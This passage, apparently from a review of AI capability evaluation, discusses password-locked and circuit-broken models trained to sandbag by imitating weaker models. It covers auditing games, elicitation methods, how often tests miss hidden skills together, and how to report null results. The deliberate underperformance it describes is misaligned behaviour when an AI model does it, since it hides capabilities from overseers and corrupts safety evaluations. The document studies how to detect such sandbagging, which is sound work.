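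Another option is to train a model to show a skill only under a specific condition, usually when the prompt contains a password. Evaluators use the password to confirm that the password-locked model has the skill, then try to elicit the skill without the password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* because they knew of only a few natural cases in which elicitation had failed. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless a password was present. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining bugs in code and, in a separate experiment with tiny models, applying sequences of simple functions.

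### Experiments on locked models

In these experiments, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance when the task required a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations to do the same. But on code explanations, performance after fine-tuning on the reference answers stayed well below its level with the password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a good deal. When a weaker model produced them, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

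Greenblatt and colleagues also tried several methods that reward correct answers instead of supplying them. These recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations, but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at it. Training by reward depends on the model sometimes producing a good answer, so all these methods would probably fail on a model that never does. Their results give average accuracy for each task and method, but not how often several methods missed the capability in the same model.

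*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a more adversarial experiment by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and another team had to identify the locked ones. The locked models, Cedar and Oak, both imitated a weaker model. Cedar did so on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking puzzles.

Prompting was unreliable, and it raised Cedar's scores less than those of some models that weren't locked. Training designed to stop refusals raised neither locked model's scores, so both methods missed Cedar. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task restored both locked models to full performance. But two successes are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%, and Taylor and colleagues don't claim a detection rate. They consider even the ten models from their trial and final games too few to estimate one.

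The result for Oak also depended on hindsight. The searching team had 80 person-hours for the phase in which it could train the models, and it ran out of time to train any of them on the hacking puzzles. It lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was underperforming on those puzzles from 75% to 45%. After the game, researchers trained Oak on one puzzle solution, which raised its score by about 35 percentage points. If they measured a miss rate after learning the answer, they would underestimate how often a team working to a deadline misses a capability. Evaluators can avoid this by mixing controls in with real targets without telling the testers which are which.

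Fine-tuning can also teach a skill instead of eliciting it. In tic-tac-toe against a program that always made the same replies, a model could succeed by repeating the moves in its one demonstration, and most models reached nearly 100%. Evaluators who use training therefore also need negative controls, models known to lack the skill, to measure how often training produces a false success.

*The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) is the best-known comparison of elicitation methods on locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skill on multiple-choice questions but steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code.

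Le and colleagues tried a different steering technique. They set part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than pushing the activity in some direction. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% or more of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. It also recovered at least 94% on two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third. Steering had therefore failed earlier at least partly because of how the researchers did it.

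Fine-tuning also recovered at least 90% on all eleven of Le and colleagues' models, while adding random noise to the parameters recovered at most 3%. A null from the noise method would be no evidence on models like these, because the method misses all of them. A set of tests that included fine-tuning would have had no joint misses. Even if the eleven models were independent, that would give an upper bound of 24% on the joint miss rate and a ratio of 4.2. But they all had the same kind of lock, so they probably count as fewer than eleven independent controls.

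The new steering method also needs examples of honest behaviour, which Le and colleagues usually obtained with the password. In one test on questions about hazardous knowledge, the method recovered about 90% of the hidden performance using a few examples unlocked with the password on school science questions. Without the password, it recovered only about 28%. An evaluator has no password for a real model, so the lower figure is the better guide to how strong the evidence from a null result with this method would be.

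### Methods that missed the same models

These papers mostly report how well each method worked on its own, so readers have to look for joint misses in the detailed results. The clearest case comes from circuit-breaking, a harder kind of lock that disrupts a model's internal activity whenever the password is absent. Le and colleagues built four copies of one such model. With the password, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the original model's, so it still had the skill. But no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden performance.

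Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, provide enough detail to count joint misses. They tested several methods on four Mistral models with the two kinds of lock that Hofstätter and colleagues used. Each kind of lock had a base version and an instruct version, which developers train further to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent:

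| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the parameters | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
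| Adjusting selected internal components | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Niyigaba and colleagues propose the method in the last row. If we count 45% or more as a detection, every method misses the circuit-broken instruct model, so the observed joint miss rate is one in four. Multiplying the six separate miss rates would instead give 1.8%. That would imply a likelihood ratio of 57, compared with 4 from the observed rate.

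Four models are too few to establish that the misses are dependent. Even if the methods missed independently at these rates, at least one joint miss would occur among four models about 7% of the time. The number of joint misses also depends on the cutoff. If 35% were enough, the proposed method would detect the skill in the last model and there would be no joint miss. Evaluators should fix the cutoff before they run the controls and use the same one for the model under test.

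The two kinds of fine-tuning miss the same three models, so using both adds little here. Prompting with five examples and fine-tuning all parameters share only one miss, so they make a better pair.

A detection can also depend on how evaluators score the output. Le and colleagues tested their steering method on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. The method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they scored only the model's choice of answer. But much of the text was incoherent, and only 35% remained when they required coherent text. If the real test requires a working program or a usable plan, a correct letter on a multiple-choice question shouldn't count as a detection.

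Two other papers suggest that methods tend to fail together. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tried seven methods on models that withheld security flaws they had found. The researchers had trained one of these models to resist several of the methods, and none of the seven drew out more than 8% of the harder flaws from it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that a few underlying factors largely describe how well models resist many different elicitation attacks. If so, a model that resists one method is more likely to resist others. Neither paper gives a joint miss rate for a natural capability.

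### Whether artificial controls are representative

The main objection to artificial controls is that a natural capability may be easier or harder to elicit, so the measured joint miss rate may not apply to it. Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons why locked models may be too easy:

- A password lock may be a simple switch, whereas a natural capability may stay hidden for more complicated reasons.
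- A locked model imitates a weaker model's attempts at the task, which gives training by reward something to build on. A real model might never make a useful attempt.
- The researchers trained the hidden skill directly, so it may be unusually close to the surface.

Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

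Controls can also make the capability too hard to elicit. Few ordinary models have been trained to resist elicitation, and their capabilities may stay hidden only because the prompt was poor. A joint miss rate measured on very resistant controls would be too high for these models. This is the safer error because it makes evaluators claim too little, but it could also lead them to dismiss useful tests.

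Results on one artificial control can be a poor guide even to results on another. Le and colleagues studied models that underperformed because of either an instruction in the prompt or fine-tuning. Their steering method recovered nearly all the hidden performance when they fitted it to and used it on the same kind of model, but almost none when they fitted it to prompted models and used it on fine-tuned ones.

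Doubt about whether the controls are representative limits the evidence in the same way as a shared flaw. Suppose 300 controls support a joint miss rate of 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the capability, if the tested model has it, differs from the controls' in a way that makes every test miss it. The likelihood ratio then falls from 100 to 9.2, and thousands more controls of the same kind could not raise it above 10.

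One reply is that the results may not depend much on how researchers create the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with the tiny models on the function task, locking some by fine-tuning and training others from the start to be locked. Fine-tuning unlocked both kinds, though the models trained from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations. Le and colleagues used rewards to train models to underperform whenever a prompt described an evaluation. Their steering method recovered 95% or more of the hidden performance in three model families. With a version that wrote out its answers freely, however, the method failed on three of four usable copies.

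These results make it more plausible that some findings carry over, but all the models are artificial. Evaluators can learn more by using several kinds of control and reporting the joint miss rate for each. If the rates are similar, the choice of control probably matters less. If they differ widely, evaluators should use the highest rate among the kinds that could plausibly resemble the target model, since an average would depend on how many controls of each kind they built. Controls also need to resemble it in whether they recognise tests and change their behaviour.

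The most direct check would use natural capabilities that evaluators discover later. They could save the results of every test they run today, then retest the same models a year later with better methods. Each capability they find by then is a natural positive control. The share of these that all the original tests missed estimates the joint miss rate, which they could compare with the rate from artificial controls. They would have to include the capabilities that the original tests detected, because a set of overturned null results contains only joint misses. The estimate would probably still be too low, because the later methods may miss some capabilities too.

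### Detection rates that developers don't publish

Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models with a known capability, but almost none report how often their methods detect it. She thinks readers can't weigh a null result at all without that rate. Her proposed reporting template includes the rate and a description of the reference model. She acknowledges that even with both, readers would still be assuming that the reference model is a good stand-in for the model being tested.

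She also did a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models. Only one result included the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none of the documents reported how strongly results depended on one another.

Kaur's template would still not be enough to combine nulls from several methods, because it covers the detection rate of only one procedure at a time. In the example with methods A and B, a developer could truthfully report a 70% detection rate for each, and readers wouldn't know whether two nulls gave a ratio of 11 or 4. To settle that, the developer would have to publish the result of every method on every control and explain how it made the controls. For two methods and 100 controls, the results would be only 200 entries of "detected" or "missed", and publishing them need not reveal dangerous details of the tasks.

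## Choosing tests that miss for different reasons

Two uses of one method miss together at least as often as the product rule predicts, because some cases are hard for that method every time. Evaluators can do better by adding a method that tends to miss different cases. The gain depends on how the methods differ, and two teams that work separately may still use similar methods.

### Methods with opposite weaknesses

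Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods. In terms of capability tests, let θ_A(x) be the probability that method A misses on case *x*, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. If the methods miss independently on any given case, both miss it with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over all cases gives

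probability that both miss = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the joint miss rate is lower than the product rule predicts.

The earlier method, A, misses with probability 0.1 on half of the cases and 0.9 on the other half. If a second method, B, has the opposite pattern, each misses half the time overall, but the probability that both miss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, on every case.

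| Source of two nulls | Joint miss rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A used twice | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Two methods that miss independently | 0.25 | 4 |
| A and B | 0.09 | 11 |

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same mathematics to hardware, such as an emergency cooling system with two pumps. Littlewood thought a negative covariance was unlikely in practice. But he pointed out that two identical designs are the worst case, other things being equal, so a different second design should help even when the covariance is positive.

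The square of θ_A(x) − θ_B(x) can't be negative, so the joint miss rate from using each method once is never higher than the average of the joint miss rates from using A twice and using B twice. An evaluator who doesn't know which method would be better to repeat therefore loses nothing, on average, by using both.

### Two ways of finding faults in railway software

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the model to how people find faults in a program. Finding faults is closer to capability testing than writing programs is, because an overlooked fault is like a missed capability.

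The data came from an experiment in which computer science students learned either to check railway signalling code by reading it or to test what the program did. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers, who each examined two simulated programs with eight planted faults apiece. The two groups often missed different faults. In the second program, 15% of the checkers but 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and only 28% of the testers missed another.

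From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that two people would be expected to overlook:

| People | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by the product rule | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, but a checker paired with a tester still did better than two checkers or two testers. In the second, the covariance was negative, and the mixed pair did better than the product rule predicts.

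Mixing two methods isn't always better than repeating one, because one may be much stronger than the other. Suppose runs are independent, and in every case a strong method has a 10% chance of missing and a weak one has a 50% chance. Two runs of the strong method will both miss 1% of the time, while one run of each will both miss 5% of the time.

The paper also gives an example in which repetition does better than mixing despite a negative covariance. The example groups the faults into two types and uses a hypothetical program in which both types are equally common. Two testers then overlook 19.2% of the faults, and a mixed pair 19.4%. But this calculation treats all faults of one type as equally hard, which makes repetition look better than it is, as Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge. When the calculation is redone with the rates for individual faults, the mixed pair does better, overlooking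 19.5% compared with 23.4% for two testers.

Either method could in principle have found every planted fault, so the experiment can't show what happens when one of the methods cannot detect a fault, or a capability, at all.

### Different methods or only different teams

Forced diversity means deliberately making tests differ in method, instead of only having separate people build them. In *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) explain that even perfectly isolated teams can't be expected to produce programs that fail independently, whereas forced diversity may achieve this. They also doubt that teams are ever perfectly isolated. Developers may have had similar educations and use the same reference books, and every team receives the same corrections to the written requirements. Similarly, evaluators who read the same papers on prompting aren't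 fully isolated from each other.

Because contact between teams can correct mistakes as well as spread them, Salako and Strigini suggest that complete isolation may not always be best.

In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (2014), Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed Knight and Leveson's missile programs. They paired each program from one university with every program from the other, an arrangement they describe as a very weak form of forced diversity. On average, both programs in a pair failed together 30 times as often as they would have if failures were independent, but only about one sixty-fourth as often as a single program failed.

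The pairs varied widely around these averages. Of the 162 pairs, 72 included a program that never failed in the experiment. In another 54, both programs sometimes failed but never on the same input. All the joint failures came from the remaining 36 pairs. A developer who builds only one pair can't know in advance which kind it will be, and neither can an evaluator who chooses two methods without trying them on positive controls.

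Popov and colleagues also compare forced diversity with letting each team choose its own method. They assume the worst case, in which any two faulty programs fail on the same inputs. In an evaluation, suppose a team's test has a disabling flaw with probability 0.1 under method A and 0.3 under method B, independently of the other team's test. If one team has to use A and the other B, both tests are flawed with probability 0.03. If each team is equally likely to choose either method, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

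If both teams were certain to choose A, the probability would be only 0.01, so forcing them to differ would do harm. With these numbers, forcing them to differ is better unless each team would choose the better method more than about 63% of the time. This threshold varies with the flaw rates but is never below 50%, so forced diversity is a sensible precaution for people who can't tell which method is better.

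Popov and colleagues accept that the forced differences may have no effect on which errors people make in a particular project.

### When a weaker test adds more

Evaluators who rank methods by how often each one detects a capability may choose the wrong second test. In the earlier example with mostly shared misses, methods A and B each missed 30 of 100 positive controls, including 25 that both missed. Suppose a third method, C, misses 50 controls, only 10 of which A also misses.

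A null from C alone gives a likelihood ratio of 2, compared with 3.3 for B. But after a null from A, a null from C raises the ratio to 10, while one from B raises it only to 4, because C detects the capability in 20 of the 30 controls that A misses and B detects it in only five. The useful figure for choosing a second test is therefore how often it detects the capability in controls that the first test missed.

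### Spreading a fixed budget

Evaluators with a limited number of runs have to decide how many methods, teams and tasks to use. Generalizability theory, a statistical approach from educational and psychological testing, starts by dividing the variance in results into components, one for each thing that differs between runs.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the method accounts for 0.3 of the variance, the team for 0.1, the task for 0.2, and everything else, including chance, for 0.4. If every team uses every method on every task, the error variance of the average result is

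0.3/(number of methods) + 0.1/(number of teams) + 0.2/(number of tasks) + 0.4/(number of runs).

| Methods | Teams | Tasks | Runs | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.155 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 0.275 |

Twelve varied runs reduce the error variance below 0.4, which one team using one method could not do even with a million tasks. The best design puts the most variety into the largest source of variance, which in this example is the method. The formula assumes that the remainder differs independently from run to run. If part of it comes from, say, one team being unusually good with one method, that part shrinks more slowly.

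To use real numbers, evaluators would have to estimate the shares from tests with mixed results, such as runs on positive controls.

Like the effective sample size, this calculation concerns the precision of an *average*, not the chance that every test misses.

A different result applies to joint misses. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate methods in certain systems that work as long as one part works, and Littlewood and colleagues applied the result to finding faults. A set of capability tests is similar to such a system because one detection is enough. If several methods are equally good, both alone and in corresponding combinations, the best approach is to use them all as evenly as possible. With three such methods, five tests should be split two, two and one. Real methods are rarely so evenly matched, but evaluators can make them more equal by giving the weaker ones more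 time.

### Choosing the next test after ten nulls

An evaluator who already has a run of nulls can use it to decide what to try next:

1. List what the past tests had in common.
2. Suppose that the model has the capability and every test missed it.
3. Name the likeliest reason.
4. Run the test that would succeed if that reason is correct.
5. If the result is another null, have a different operator repeat that test from scratch, with nothing carried over.

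Littlewood and Miller describe a method as a series of decisions and show that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. The list in the first step can likewise record each decision behind the tests, including the model version, harness, prompts, token limit, tasks and grader.

Suppose that a model has failed ten hacking tests. All ten used one harness and a limit of 2 million tokens, each task involved a weakness in a single program, and the model had its usual refusal training. As in the earlier shared-flaw example, there is a 10% chance that a capable model would fail every test because of a shared flaw, and otherwise each test has a 50% chance of detecting the capability. The evaluator divides the 10% as follows:

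- 5% for a token limit that is too low
- 2% for a fault in the harness
- 2% for tasks that don't cover the skill
- 1% for refusal training that leads to vague, incomplete answers

After ten nulls, the token limit accounts for about half of the remaining probability that a capable model would have failed them all. The next test should therefore use a much higher limit. Suppose that only one of these flaws can be present, and that a test designed to avoid it detects the capability 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if every new test also returns a null:

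| Tests so far | Joint miss rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original tests | 0.101 | 9.9 |
| Plus one with a much higher token limit | 0.055 | 18 |
| Plus one with a different harness | 0.037 | 27 |
| Plus one with tasks on whole networks | 0.019 | 52 |
| Plus one on a version without refusal training | 0.010 | 99 |

Four well-chosen tests raise the ratio tenfold, whereas ninety more of the original kind would leave it at 10.

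Repetition now becomes useful again, because half of the remaining joint miss rate comes from the chance that the token limit was the problem and the longer test missed anyway. Another null raises the ratio to about 180 if a new operator repeats that test and its misses are independent, which is why the last step requires a fresh start.

The probabilities in this example are guesses, and another evaluator might divide the 10% differently. The procedure still helps if the guesses are only roughly right, because even a poor guess leads to a test that addresses some possible flaw, which an eleventh identical test would not do. If a positive control is available, running it through the original tests may be an easier way to check for a broken harness or grader.

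### What variety costs

Using more methods leaves less time for each, so splitting a small budget too many ways may produce several poor tests instead of one good one. Suppose one method misses a capability 30% of the time when a team spends its whole budget on it. If the team divides the budget among four methods and each misses 60% of the time, independently, all four miss 13% of the time, which is an improvement. If each misses 80% of the time, all four miss 41% of the time, and the team would have done better with one method.

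Tests with different names can also overlap. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. She concludes that the two benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. By her other measurements, they were about as far from each other as from ordinary use, so they aren't duplicates. But an evaluator who got null results on both would have tested a narrower range of attacks than one would expect from two separate benchmarks.

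The procedure for choosing the next test also can't address a flaw that nobody has thought of. If the evaluator in the hacking example assigns another 1% probability to such flaws, the ratio after all four new tests is 50 instead of 99, and no number of tests aimed at the listed flaws can raise it above 100. Asking people from other fields to add to the list may help, but the evaluator still has to leave some probability for flaws they miss too.

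### A second line of evidence

Evaluators can also look for evidence other than capability tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether different arguments for one claim could increase confidence in it, much as different components can make a system more reliable, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out a detailed example in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

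They claim that a software-based safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is called on to act. One line of evidence is 4,602 tests without a failure, which depends on the oracle, the means of deciding whether each result was correct. The other is a formal check that the software meets its specification, which depends on the specification being right. The oracle and the specification may be wrong together, because someone who misunderstands what the system should do could write both.

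In one example, either line of evidence alone leaves a 12% probability that the claim is false. Using both lowers that to 4.5%, a reduction of almost two thirds. Multiplying the two 12% probabilities would have given 1.4%.

In a less favourable example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. The formal check alone then leaves a doubt of 12%, and the tests alone leave 7.4%. Adding the formal check to the tests lowers the doubt only slightly, to 6.2%.

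If the two assumptions are even more closely linked, adding a successful formal check can slightly *increase* the doubt. In this model, software always passes the check when the specification is wrong, so a pass makes a wrong specification more likely. That makes a wrong oracle more likely too, which weakens the evidence from the tests. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this would happen when real experts assess real systems.

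For capability nulls, a second line of evidence might be that the model fails a necessary step, or that its training data contained little about the subject. If there are no false alarms, further nulls can't backfire as the formal check did, but they can easily add little. If the test of the necessary step used the same faulty harness as the original ten tests, one fault could explain both sets of failures. Evidence about the training data doesn't depend on the harness, so it may add more even if it is weaker on its own.

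The same issue arises in safety cases for AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument about cyber misuse and conjectures that even its most basic claims would be hard to establish with very high confidence. That argument requires several independent claims to all be true. The paper suggests that supporting one claim with several diverse arguments might work better. Littlewood and Wright's examples show that any improvement would depend on which assumptions those arguments share.

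### What to report

Readers can't judge how varied a set of tests was unless evaluators say what they counted as a separate trial. Evaluators using Kaur's reporting template therefore state the trial unit (which may be a prompt, a whole campaign or a replication), the number of trials and harmful results in that unit, and how many responses they sampled for each prompt.

Her Claude 2 example shows why the unit matters. Four harmful cases among 328 prompts give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce harm. But users receive responses, and readers can't calculate how often a response is harmful without the missing counts.

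The template's entries on dependence cover only one procedure at a time. For a set of procedures, evaluators should also report which parts the tests shared and how often they missed the same positive controls. If evaluators have no controls, they can at least estimate the probability of a flaw that would disable every test, and explain how they arrived at it.

In the hacking example, a good entry would record that one team ran one method on ten tasks, with one harness and one token limit, and that nobody repeated the work from scratch. "Ten tests, no successes" would be accurate but leave out most of what a reader needs.
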